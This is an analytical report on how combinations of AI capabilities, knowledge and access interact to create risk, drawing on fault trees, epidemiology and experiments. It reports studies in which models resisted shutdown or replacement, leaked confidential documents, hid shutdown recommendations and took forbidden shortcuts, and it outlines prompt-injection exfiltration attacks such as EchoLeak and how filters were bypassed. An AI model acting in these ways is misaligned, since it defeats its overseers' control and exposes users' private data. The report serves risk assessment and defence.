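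The additive baseline is the right one for decisions about expected harm, because a company's losses depend on the number of extra breaches, not on the ratio of the risks. In the table, giving a system cybersecurity knowledge doubles the risk whether or not it has access, but this adds one breach per 1,000 companies without access and five with it. If a breach costs $1 million, the knowledge adds an expected cost of $1,000 a year without access and $5,000 with it, which the company can compare with the value of the knowledge. Epidemiologists have argued about the same choice for decades, and according to Whitcomb and Naimi (2023), recent work favors the additive scale, partly because it matters for preventing disease whatever the underlying biology. If breaches differ in size, f should be the expected loss instead of the probability.

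With three or more aspects, it is easy to choose a faulty baseline. La Torre and D'Urso (2026), in *Evaluating synergistic effects among multiple factors in disease causation*, propose an index that divides the excess risk from all the factors together by the summed excess risks of every smaller combination. They read a value above 1 as synergy. The figures for R, K and A give 99/24, or about 4.1. But if the effects of three aspects simply added up, the index would be one third, not 1, because the sum includes each aspect's own effect three times, once alone and twice in pairs. La Torre and D'Urso obtained 0.756 for alcohol, smoking and high cholesterol as causes of an eye disease, and concluded that the joint effect did not exceed additivity, which does not follow because 0.756 is above one third.

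### Conditions that must all hold

The simplest reason for a positive interaction is that the harm requires both aspects. Fault trees represent this requirement with an AND gate, which passes a failure upward only if all the events below it occur, whereas an OR gate does so if at least one of them occurs.

Analysts use the tree to find the cut sets. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) defines a cut set as a set of basic events that causes the accident, and calls it minimal if no smaller part of it would cause the accident. In the reactor example from the first section, the pump and the valve form one minimal cut set once the pipe has broken. Their shared power supply forms another by itself, so minimal cut sets can differ in size.

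The basic events in a reactor are breakdowns, but in AI they often involve no malfunction. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that an AI hazard is often a capability, property or tendency of a model. A minimal cut set for a break-in might therefore consist of reasoning, knowledge and access.

Assessors who know the risk for each combination can sometimes prove that such an AND-condition exists. Of the 100 breaches among companies whose system has all three aspects, at most four would also have happened with reasoning and knowledge alone, at most eight with reasoning and access alone, and at most ten with knowledge and access alone. These add up to at most 22, so at least 78 breaches needed all three aspects.

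VanderWeele and Richardson (2012), in *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures*, prove a version of this argument for any number of causes. The argument requires that the groups be comparable, meaning that the companies with all three aspects would have suffered about as many breaches as the others if their systems had been the same. It also requires that one company's system not affect another's outcome, which would be false for an attack that spreads between networks.

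Knowledge and access pass the same test. Together they lead to ten breaches, of which at most seven (two plus five) would have happened with only one of them, so at least three needed both. Yet this pair has no interaction on the multiplicative scale, so a multiplicative interaction of zero is not evidence that two aspects cause harm separately.

Ordinary fault trees also assume that a failed system does not recover when something else breaks. *Actual causality in fault trees* explains that a cut set therefore remains a cut set when more events are added. This assumption may fail for AI because an additional capability can prevent harm. For example, the system that plans well would be safer if it understood side effects. The model that VanderWeele and Richardson use can represent this because it allows the absence of a factor to be part of a cause. An assessor could then list "plans well"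 and "does not understand side effects" as two conditions that must both hold.

### Raising one aspect at a time

Bottleneck analysis cannot find every risk that needs two aspects, because assessors raise only one at a time. Suppose that harm occurs exactly when a system has both X and Y, and that the system now has neither. Raising either one alone causes no harm, so the assessor does not discover that a system with both would be dangerous.

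*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) uses the same structure for a formal theorem. Its counterexample has two capabilities and one rule, under which the two together lead to a forbidden outcome. Each capability is safe alone but the combination is not, so testing components separately cannot in general prove that the whole is safe.

The problem remains when aspects come in degrees. Suppose two aspects have levels from 0 to 10, and harm becomes possible when the product of the levels reaches 50. A system at level 4 on both has a product of 16. Raising only one aspect to its maximum gives 40, which is still below 50, but raising both gives 100.

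Engineers have long known that failures can cause problems together that none of them causes alone. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) describes a motor that receives fuel through two parallel pipes, each with two valves in a row. Any of the four valves can stick open or closed, giving eight possible single failures. No single failure stops the fuel when the motor needs it or makes it impossible to shut the fuel off, but six pairs of failures do one or the other. For instance, if one valve sticks closed in each pipe, the motor gets no fuel. The handbook recommends a table of double failures for small systems like this one, but warns that the method can handle only a limited number of combinations.

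The number of aspects assessors have to raise together depends on how many the system lacks, not on the size of the cut set. If a system has none of R, K and A, raising one aspect reveals a risk of at most 0.005, and raising two reveals a risk of at most 0.010. Assessors find the risk of 0.100 only if they raise all three. If the system already reasons well, they can find it by raising knowledge and access together, and if it also has privileged access, they need to raise only knowledge. Second-order assessment can therefore find some three-part risks, provided that assessors start from an accurate description of what the system already has.

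Bottleneck analysis would find more if assessors read its instructions loosely. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to consider the highest level of a reasoning capability that could arise across the system's possible resources, contexts, reconfigurations and uses. One assessor could take this to include new access as well as better reasoning, and so find the break-in, but an assessor who followed the instruction to hold all other aspects constant would miss it. The instructions should make clear which reading is correct, because the two assessors could reach very different results for the same system.

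### The three effects restated

These definitions help clarify two of the three effects assessors look for in a pair of aspects. Two aspects create a new pathway if they belong to the same minimal cut set, so that neither would complete it without the other. In the purest case, each aspect alone leaves the risk at its background level, and the whole increase comes from their interaction. Two aspects amplify a risk if at least one of them raises it on its own and the two together raise it by more than the sum of their separate increases.

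The same pair of aspects can both open a new pathway and amplify an existing risk. Of the ten breaches with both knowledge and access, at least three needed the two together, so the combination opened a new pathway for those companies. Up to seven would have happened with one aspect alone. Across all 1,000 companies, the pair amplifies an existing risk. Assessors who disagree about which effect a pair has may only be looking at different groups of companies.

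A change in the kind of risk is harder to express, because f is a single number. Sometimes "kind" seems to mean severity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* reports that early work on catastrophic risk expected advanced AI to create "qualitatively different risks", including large-scale or irreversible harm. Stamatelatos and colleagues classify a valve that has stuck closed as a fault that becomes catastrophic if a second fault occurs. Both cases involve a scale of harm, and a combination can move the system past an important point on it.

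Such a threshold can be gradual. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* illustrates this with an S-shaped curve that turns a score into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the curve gives the probability of a disaster, a system starts with a score of −6, and each of two aspects adds 3 points. The probability is about 0.2% with neither aspect, 4.7% with one and 50% with both. Both aspects add the same amount to the score, but the second raises the probability much more than the first. If the system starts at 0 instead, the probabilities are 50%, 95% and almost 100%, so the second aspect adds much less than the first. The interaction can therefore be positive or negative, depending on the starting score.

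At other times "kind" means a different outcome, as when a system that could only copy a company's records becomes able to destroy them. An analyst would draw a separate fault tree for the destruction of records, and the pair would be a new pathway in that tree. La Torre and D'Urso call a combination of risk factors a "qualitatively distinct" cause of the same disease, so for them the difference is in the mechanism.

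A change in kind is therefore either amplification past a threshold or a new pathway, often to an outcome that the assessors had not considered. It is still worth asking about separately, because it may need a different remedy. A company can insure itself against more thefts of the usual size, but insurance will not restore records that the company has not backed up.

### Whether part of the triple would be enough

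Wisakanto and colleagues claim that sophisticated attack planning requires reasoning, knowledge and access together, which is too strong. A system with reasoning and knowledge can plan an attack without access, and a person can describe the network to it and carry out the plan. Access would only improve the plan, by showing the system how the network is built.

The claim is more plausible for the break-in itself, as long as no person or other AI system supplies what is missing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* criticizes formulas that multiply capability, access and other factors, partly because such help is possible. These formulas make the whole risk zero if any factor is zero, which needs to be justified for each pathway.

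The effect on the estimate can be large. Suppose a system has reasoning and knowledge but no access, and there is a 30% chance that an employee or another AI system gives it access at the start of the year. The risk of a breach is then:

0.7 × 0.004 + 0.3 × 0.100 = 0.0328

This is about eight times the table's figure for reasoning and knowledge. The lower figure is correct only for a company that can make sure nobody provides the access.

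Reasoning and knowledge are also not independent. The workbook's scales for domain knowledge cover patterns of reasoning as well as facts, including adversarial reasoning in cybersecurity, so a system near the top of that scale must already reason well about attacks. The rows of the table for systems with knowledge but no reasoning may therefore describe systems that cannot exist. In that case, nobody can measure the three-way interaction, because the formula needs all eight risks. Assessors could avoid this problem by comparing versions of a system that someone can build, such as one model with and without a set of security manuals.

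One aspect can also produce another. A system with enough reasoning and knowledge might find a flaw in the network and use it to gain privileged access. VanderWeele and Richardson analyze an abstract case like this, in which two factors together produce a third, and the third alone determines the outcome. The first two appear to interact only when the analysis leaves out the third. One assessor might therefore blame a break-in on the combination of reasoning and knowledge while another blames access alone, even though they agree about every step.

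### Removing one aspect

When a harm requires several aspects, removing any one of them can prevent most of it. In the table, a system with all three aspects leads to 100 breaches per 1,000 companies. Removing access leaves 4 breaches (a 96% reduction), removing knowledge leaves 8 (92%) and removing reasoning leaves 10 (90%). These reductions add up to 278%, so the breaches can't be divided into shares caused by each aspect. Similarly, smoking and asbestos together cause more lung cancer than their separate effects would suggest, and *Bayesian estimation of the measurement of interactions in epidemiological studies* notes that reducing either one also reduces the risk attributable to the other.

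A company can therefore remove whichever aspect is easiest. This will often be access, because the company sets the permissions, whereas a user can restore missing knowledge by pasting a manual into the prompt.

But removing an aspect blocks only the pathways that need it. The epidemiology primer *Educational note* explains that a disease typically has many sets of causes, each sufficient to cause it, and that one factor may belong to several sets. For example, a heart attack in a younger woman may result from a set of causes that includes smoking and oral contraceptives, while an older man may have one without either. The philosopher J. L. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Privileged access fits this description because it is necessary for one way of breaking in but not for others.

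Suppose a company has identified three minimal cut sets for the theft of its customer records:

- reasoning, knowledge and privileged access
- reasoning, knowledge and an administrator whom the system can deceive
- privileged access and a document with hidden instructions

Removing access blocks the routes that use it, but the system could still deceive the administrator. Removing knowledge leaves the hidden-instructions route open. To block all three routes, the company could remove access and require a second person to approve whatever the administrator does at the system's request. Stamatelatos and colleagues use the term "success set" for a group of events whose prevention rules out the accident. Analysts can find one by choosing at least one event from every minimal cut set.

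The company should also account for these substitutes when it estimates its remaining risk. Going by the table, taking access away from a system with all three aspects would lower the chance of a breach from 10% to 0.4%. If there is a 30% chance that someone restores the access, the chance of a breach would fall only to about 3.3%. A success set also protects only against the cut sets the company has listed, so a route that nobody has thought of remains open.

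## Experiments that add or remove one aspect

The breach figures in the previous section are invented, but researchers have measured parts of such tables on real systems. They usually run the same test twice, changing one thing, such as a piece of information, a permission or a spending limit. To calculate the interaction of two aspects, they need four results: with both aspects, with each one alone, and with neither. Most experiments produce only two or three of these, though three are sometimes enough.

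### A capable model with a description of the flaw

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ten language models could exploit 15 one-day vulnerabilities in real software running in an isolated environment. One-day vulnerabilities are flaws that are publicly known but not yet fixed in the software being attacked. Every model had tools such as a web browser and a terminal, and could read a published description of each flaw.

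With the description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws in at least one of five attempts, while GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none. When Fang and colleagues withheld the description, GPT-4 exploited only one. They didn't test the weaker models without the description, but those models would almost certainly have exploited none, since they failed even with it.

| | Without the description | With the description |
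|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 (assumed) | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 13 |

interaction = 13 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 12 of the 15 flaws, or 80 percentage points

By the counting argument from the previous section, at least 12 of GPT-4's 13 successes needed both the stronger model and the description, which is as close to an AND gate as most real experiments will get.

It is less clear which aspects the experiment combined. The description covered one weakness in one program rather than a whole field, so it was not domain knowledge in CARMA's sense. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also differ in many abilities. Fang and colleagues observed that the weaker models seemed much worse at using tools, but did not test this separately.

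The description might have helped GPT-4 to find the flaw, to exploit it, or both. Without the description, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases, but exploited only one of them. With the description, 40% of its individual attempts succeeded. At that rate, one attempt at each of the five flaws would give two successes, while five attempts at each would give about four. If GPT-4 found each flaw in only one of its five attempts, it had only one chance to exploit it. Its one success would then be not far below the expected two, so most of the benefit may have come from not having to search.

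Later evaluations found smaller effects. *CVE-Bench* (2025) tested agents on flaws in real web applications. The best agents built on GPT-4o exploited 13% of flaws in a setting that imitates undisclosed flaws, and 25% in a one-day setting. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on 110 flaws in 15 web applications, and on eight imitation company networks with 156 internal computers. In the web tasks, the system gets only the application's address at the lowest level of information, then also learns which pages have flaws, and finally what type of flaw each page has. In the network tasks, the extra information is a map of the network and then specific hints. The best system was GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

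| Test | Less information | More information | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 | 7% | 87% | 80 points |
| *CVE-Bench*, best agents | 13% | 25% | 12 points |
| Liu and colleagues, web applications | 16.1% | 33.0% | 16.9 points |
| Liu and colleagues, company networks | 31.7% | 46.3% | 14.6 points |

The rows show that the near-perfect AND gate of 2024 is not typical. They do not show that information has become less important, because the tasks, the hints and the number of attempts all differ. This pattern may also disappear as models improve, because a model that can find flaws by itself no longer needs a description. The systems that Liu and colleagues tested found flaws outside the benchmark, including a previously unknown one in the popular program ComfyUI. Assessors should therefore repeat such experiments with each new model before relying on withholding information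 as a safeguard.

Resources can matter as much as hints. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) varied how much money an agent could spend on each cybersecurity task. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 11.0% of the tasks on a $5 budget and 19.2% on a $10 budget. An assessor who tested the model only with the smaller budget would have considerably underestimated how many tasks it could solve.

Other kinds of help made little difference to whether models succeeded in *ExploitBench* (Lee, 2026), which divides an attack on V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, into 16 measurable achievements. Lee tried coaching the models during the attack and managing what stayed in their working context. For models with a large context, both kinds of help could save time and money, but the models could succeed without them. Publicly available models routinely crashed the program but did not reliably get past its defenses. Results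 from an unreleased model showed that doing so was possible within 300 turns, so the limiting factor in this test was the model's own skill.

Withholding information from a model is a fair test only if the model didn't already learn it in training. In the 2024 experiment, four of the 15 flaws dated from before GPT-4's training cutoff, so its training data might have covered them. When given the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited 9 of the 11 newer flaws, almost the same share as in the full set. *CyberGym-E2E* also compared older flaws with newer ones and found no significant effect of memorization.

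### Skills that multiply

Researchers cannot remove deductive reasoning from a finished model, but they can train experimental models and watch separate skills develop. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained image generators on simple figures that varied in shape, color and size. They left some combinations, such as small blue triangles, out of the training images and checked whether the model could still draw them. The model learned rough shapes and sizes early but kept using red, the most common color in the training data. It did not learn to make small triangles blue until around the 40th pass through the data, and its score for the whole combination then rose suddenly.

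Okawa and colleagues explain the jump as the result of multiplying probabilities. If a task needs several skills that succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing it is the product of each skill's chance of success. The table shows how that chance changes as every skill improves in equal steps.

| Success rate of each skill | Task with 2 skills | Task with 5 skills | Task with 10 skills |
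|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 49% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose an attack needs five skills, and each new version of a model improves every skill by ten percentage points. An assessor who tests only the whole attack would see success rates of 3%, 8% and 17% in three successive versions, and might conclude the model is still far from dangerous. Two versions later the rate would be 59%. Testing each skill separately would have given an earlier warning.

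Bottleneck analysis would not have helped much here. If all five skills are at 50%, raising one to 100% only doubles the attack's success rate, from about 3% to 6%. As in the telephone fraud, the interaction is zero on the multiplicative baseline but very large on the additive one.

Okawa and colleagues also offer a formula for how long a combined ability takes to appear. If a model has a chance p of learning each of n skills at every training step, and never forgets one, the chance that it has all of them after t steps is:

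P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 5%, for example, the model has about a 50% chance of having any given skill after 14 steps, but only about a 0.1% chance of having all of ten particular skills. The chance of having all ten passes 50% at step 53. For 100 skills, this happens at step 97, so ten times as many skills take less than twice as long. The chance of having all ten rises more slowly than the chance of having one, taking 58 steps rather than 42 to go from 10% to 90%. The rise looks sudden because the chance first stays close to zero for a long time.

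Okawa and colleagues defined the score for a combination as the product of the probabilities that shape, color and size were right, which weakens the experiment as evidence for multiplication. When they used an additive score, progress looked smooth. The appropriate score depends on the task. A drawing of a small red triangle can be partly right, but a burglar who gets through four of five locked doors has not reached the safe. The researchers also warn that their findings may not carry over directly to large models.

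### Whether models can combine the skills they have

The product assumes that a model with all the necessary skills can also use them together. Several teams have tested this with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. In an experiment reported in *OMEGA* (2025), models practiced two mathematical skills separately, without seeing any problem that needed both. They often reached more than 69% accuracy on the individual skills. For two skills at 69%, a simple product would predict about 48% accuracy on the combined problems. In almost all cases, however, models that had mastered both skills failed to generalize to problems that required them together.

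Practice at combining problems seems to help models solve longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) compared ordinary reinforcement learning with training on pairs of problems in which the second required the answer to the first. The test problems had three parts, one more than in training. Accuracy rose from 40% to 69% for the smallest model (four billion parameters) and from 58% to 78% for the largest (30 billion).

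*Select and Improve* (2026) varied the training models received before reinforcement learning. Some models' earlier training included two-part algebra problems, while others' included only the separate skills. All the models then underwent reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. Those that had trained on two-part problems improved substantially, while the others did not improve at all. The two kinds of training therefore interact, since reinforcement learning on long problems helped only the models that had already practiced combining skills.

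This result conflicts with an earlier 2025 result in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they already had. *Select and Improve* acknowledges the conflict but does not resolve it. In September 2026, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* still described the effects of such training on combining skills as much less studied than those of other methods.

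Whether a model can combine its skills also depends on how the task fits them together. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The expression (8 + 4) × (9 − 3) multiplies the results of two separate calculations, whereas 8 + (4 × (9 − 3)) nests one operation inside another. Both use the same three operations, but models learned balanced structures like the first sooner and continued to have trouble with structures that nest to the right, like the second. A list of a model's skills is therefore not enough to predict which combined tasks it can do.

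These experiments used mathematics and puzzles, so they are not direct evidence about dangerous tasks. Assessors can still usefully ask, for any pair of capabilities, whether the model has practiced tasks that need both. If it hasn't, assessors who rely on its scores on the separate skills may overestimate what it can do. A little further training could then produce a dangerous combination without adding a new skill, and an assessment from before that training would be out of date.

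### Goals, threats and permission

Other experiments keep the model the same and change its situation. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study of June 2025, models worked for fictional companies. Some faced a conflict between their assigned goal and the company's new direction, and some faced replacement. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conflict alone was enough to make models leak confidential documents, and that the threat of replacement alone also produced harmful actions. The two conditions could still amplify each other.

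A larger follow-up from the UK AI Security Institute, *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), could in principle measure that amplification. The researchers ran 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces and collected 628,653 samples. They counted how often a model took an unsanctioned action, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting it down. They varied 12 features of the situation independently, and six of the workplaces included both goal conflict and threats. The table shows the share of runs in those six that the sampling plan assigned to each combination of the two.

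| | No threat | Threat of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| No goal conflict | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Goal conflict | 18.75% | 37.5% |

The remaining quarter of the runs had milder threats, or threats to a different AI system. The runs therefore include all four conditions needed to calculate the interaction, but the paper doesn't report how often models misbehaved in each. Its statistical model assumes that each feature multiplies the odds of misbehavior by the same amount whatever the other features are, so it cannot reveal an interaction on that scale. The institute has published the transcripts, so another team could calculate the interaction without running new tests.

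Järviniemi and colleagues did briefly look for interactions between other features. They tested whether models cared more about an action's chance of success when they had an explicit goal, when nobody was reviewing their work, or when they had particular instructions on how to reason. None of the results was significant. They did not look further, partly because they expected interactions to be smaller than the separate effects and to average out across models and workplaces. This is a reasonable argument for not looking for interactions when studying AI systems in general, but it is less relevant to an assessor, who usually has to judge one system in one setting, where interactions would not average out.

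In their data, the effect of goal conflict depends on the setting. In one workplace, a user asks the model to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models nearly always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but often failed to when there was one. The reason seems harmless, because the transcripts show that the models often asked the user for clarification first. When the researchers excluded this workplace and three other ambiguous ones, the effect of goal conflict shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models.

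*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides enough figures for a calculation. The researchers gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a model had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall and could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The researchers varied whether the rules allowed the shortcut and whether it would help. Each result below covers 210 runs, and the two figures for permitted shortcuts are calculated from the differences the paper reports.

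| | Shortcut does not help | Shortcut helps |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Not tested | 4 |
| Permitted | 1 | 17 |

If x is the missing number, the interaction is (17 − 1 − 4 + x) / 210. Since x cannot be negative, the interaction is at least 12 in 210, or 5.7 percentage points. Permission and usefulness together therefore increased shortcuts by more than the sum of their separate effects. But the estimate is based on few cases, and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts in the whole experiment, so the interaction may not be typical of other models.

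Blocking the official procedure, so that only a forbidden shortcut could complete the task, had the largest effect. The number of shortcuts rose from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. Telling models that the task was critically important made no difference, and adding an existential threat lowered the shortcut rate by only half a percentage point.

Zhang and colleagues found that threats had a much larger effect. They tested 15 models in conversations where a simulated person asks an AI agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept being shut down. Twelve of the scenarios have variants that each weaken one of eight pressures toward self-preservation. Agents prevented the outcome the person needed in 24% of conversations when they faced deletion, and in 12% when they faced restriction instead.

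The two experiments may disagree because they measured different behavior in different models. The disagreement may also arise because Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues added pressure to a fairly ordinary situation, while Zhang and colleagues removed one pressure and left the other seven in place. If pressures work mainly in combination, removing one will have a much larger effect than adding one. The invented breach figures follow the same pattern, since privileged access alone adds 4 breaches per 1,000 companies, but removing it from a system with all three aspects prevents 96. An experiment that only adds aspects, or only removes them, can therefore mislead readers about how much each one matters.

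### Novices in the laboratory

An AI system's user also contributes skill, which CARMA's four categories leave out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to produce a virus. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. The participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance.

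Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core series of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. On one of the tasks, growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, which falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). People with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, but the 95% interval (0.74 to 2.62) includes 1, which would mean no effect.

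The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit for the core series. Its designers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also used models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

The low success rate in both groups would also make sense if the work requires both knowledge and practical skill, and AI supplies only the knowledge. A chatbot can explain a technique, but a beginner still has to carry it out by hand and notice when something looks wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos demonstrate such skills better than text does. If this explanation is right, AI would help a trained biologist more than a beginner. The trial cannot confirm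 this because it included no trained biologists. Alternatively, the tasks may have been too hard to learn in eight weeks.

Hong and colleagues tested whether the benefit of AI depended on a participant's background. For the cell task, they found no significant interaction with prior biology experience (p = 0.27), nonverbal reasoning (p = 0.90) or experience with AI (p = 0.12). But 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience, so the biology comparison was mostly among people with little experience.

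*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study of computer-based biology tasks. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions, while 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks. Since the two groups did different tasks, a difference in how much AI helped them could come from the people or from the tasks. To measure the interaction between AI and skill, researchers would need beginners and experts to do the same tasks, with and without AI.

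### Why few experiments measure interactions

Most of these experiments changed information, permission or resources, because those are easy to take away. Nobody can remove a finished model's ability to plan and leave everything else intact. Fang and colleagues replaced the whole model, and the training experiments used mathematics problems and smaller models. The evidence is therefore much better on how a capability combines with some form of access than on how two capabilities combine. AI companies could improve on this by testing several versions saved during the training of one model. Those versions would differ less than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do, though still in more than one skill.

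Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible. The 12 features in the UK study have between two and eight settings each, which gives 7,372,800 combinations, almost 12 times the number of samples. The researchers therefore chose settings at random, so that every pair of settings occurs in many runs even though most complete combinations never occur. With only two features, testing every combination is practical. *PropensityBench* (2025) put AI agents under increasing pressure and gave the forbidden tools either harmful-sounding or harmless-sounding names. Its charts show both versions at each level of pressure, so readers can see whether the name matters more as pressure increases.

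Measuring an interaction also takes more data than measuring a separate effect. In an experiment with equal numbers of runs in all four conditions, the uncertainty of the interaction is about twice that of the average effect of either aspect. Researchers therefore need about four times as many runs to detect an interaction as large as that average effect. If an experiment designed to measure separate effects finds no significant interaction, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

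Results near 0% or 100% cause another problem, because they leave little room for change in one direction. In one of the UK study's workplaces, Llama 3.3 70B took the unsanctioned action in 7,107 of 7,118 runs, so no added threat could have raised the rate noticeably. GPT-5 never took the unsanctioned action in 10 of the 11 workplaces, so no safeguard could have lowered its rate there. An apparent lack of interaction in such cases may only mean that the test was too easy or too hard.

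Järviniemi and colleagues prefer to compare odds partly for this reason. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by about five and the second by less than 1.2. Comparing odds doesn't work when success rates are zero, however. GPT-3.5 exploited no flaws with the description and presumably none without it, so the ratio between the two is meaningless. Researchers can avoid this problem by including easier tasks that even the weaker model sometimes completes and harder ones that the stronger model sometimes fails.

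## Incidents in which several aspects came together

An experimenter can remove one aspect and rerun the test, but investigators of a real incident usually have to infer from the surviving records what would have happened without that aspect. Incidents are still worth studying because they involve real products and companies and sometimes reveal combinations that nobody had thought to test.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

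In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) described the best-known dangerous combination in AI security. He warned against giving an AI agent three things at once: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker might have written, and a way to send information out. An attacker can then hide instructions in the text that make the agent send out the private data, as in the first section's example of the document store. Willison had earlier named this kind of attack "prompt injection".

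In CARMA's terms, the access to private data and the outbound channel are affordances, and the ability to take in outside text is a source aspect too. The attack also needs a fourth condition, that the model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions in the material it reads. This condition is easy to overlook because Willison considers it true of language models in general. If a model could reliably tell them apart, the other three aspects would be much less dangerous together.

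Willison listed 17 products in which researchers had found such a flaw since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel. The products could still read private data and outside text, but the known attack no longer worked, which is fair evidence that the attack needed the channel. It is weaker evidence that the products became safe, since they may have had other channels that nobody had found.

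EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is one of the best-documented examples. Copilot searches an employee's emails and files to answer questions. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could plant instructions in an ordinary-looking email. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, it could retrieve that email along with internal documents, follow the instructions and send confidential details to an outside server, all without the employee clicking on anything.

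The researchers got past Copilot's filter for injected instructions, a second filter that removed outside links from its answers, and a restriction on which websites its interface could contact. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) states that Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and the public learned of it on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

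Without access to internal files, Copilot would have had nothing confidential to reveal, and if it had read only messages from colleagues, the outsider's instructions would not have reached it. Both are fairly safe inferences. The evidence about the outbound channel is more direct, because Reddy and Gujral describe the attack in stages. In one version, the data left only if the employee clicked a link. In another, the restriction on websites kept the data from leaving at all. The theft became automatic only when the researchers found a channel that the restriction allowed.

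An older flaw in Copilot, described in *Trust No AI* (2024), supports this. Researchers discovered it in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it in July. The attack also began with an email from outside and made Copilot gather information from the inbox, but the user had to click a link before the data left. The three aspects together therefore created a new risk pathway, and a better outbound channel later amplified the risk by removing the need for a click.

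EchoLeak shows that a combination of aspects could have caused a data theft, but the only known attackers were researchers demonstrating the flaw. Reddy and Gujral overstate this when they call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from an AI system in commercial use. Willison's list also contains earlier demonstrations against commercial products.

A user can also assemble the combination even if no vendor designed it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to tools, makes it easy to add one tool that reads email and another that opens web pages. Separate assessments of the two tools might find nothing alarming. GitHub's official MCP server provided the whole combination by itself. It could read private code and public issue reports, which anyone can write, and it could publish material where outsiders would see it.

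### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta turned Willison's warning into a design rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, concerns three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally

"Changing state" covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment. An agent that works without supervision may have no more than two of the three properties within a session. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must provide another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions.

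Willison's version is about stolen data, while Meta's also covers injected instructions that make an agent damage something. Meta's main example is an agent that manages a person's email, and a developer could make this agent safer in three ways. The restrictions imply the losses in the last column.

| Property removed | What the developer changes | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent reads email only from trusted senders | Summaries of messages from strangers |
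| B | The agent works in a test environment without sensitive data | Help with the real inbox |
| C | The agent writes only to trusted recipients, or a person approves each draft | Automatic replies to new contacts |

Meta's rule amounts to a judgment about a three-way interaction, in which any two properties are tolerable but all three together are not. Developers can apply it without estimating a probability, which makes it much quicker than scoring scenarios in CARMA's workbook. The rule also accounts for when an agent has each property. Meta allows an agent to browse the web and then switch to internal systems, provided it loses the ability to communicate before it gains that access. The agent has all three properties at some point in the session, but never all at once. CARMA's matrix of pairs has no obvious place to record whether the properties overlap in time.

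In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule's simplicity but objected that Meta's diagram labeled the combination of A and C "safe". An agent with no private data can still do harm if a stranger's text can make it act. Meta replied that B includes every sensitive system, not just private data, so an agent without B can change only things that do not matter. It also changed the label to "lower risk". The reply is consistent, but it relies on developers correctly deciding which systems are sensitive. For example, a company's social media account contains nothing secret, yet a stranger who could make an agent post from it could embarrass the company badly.

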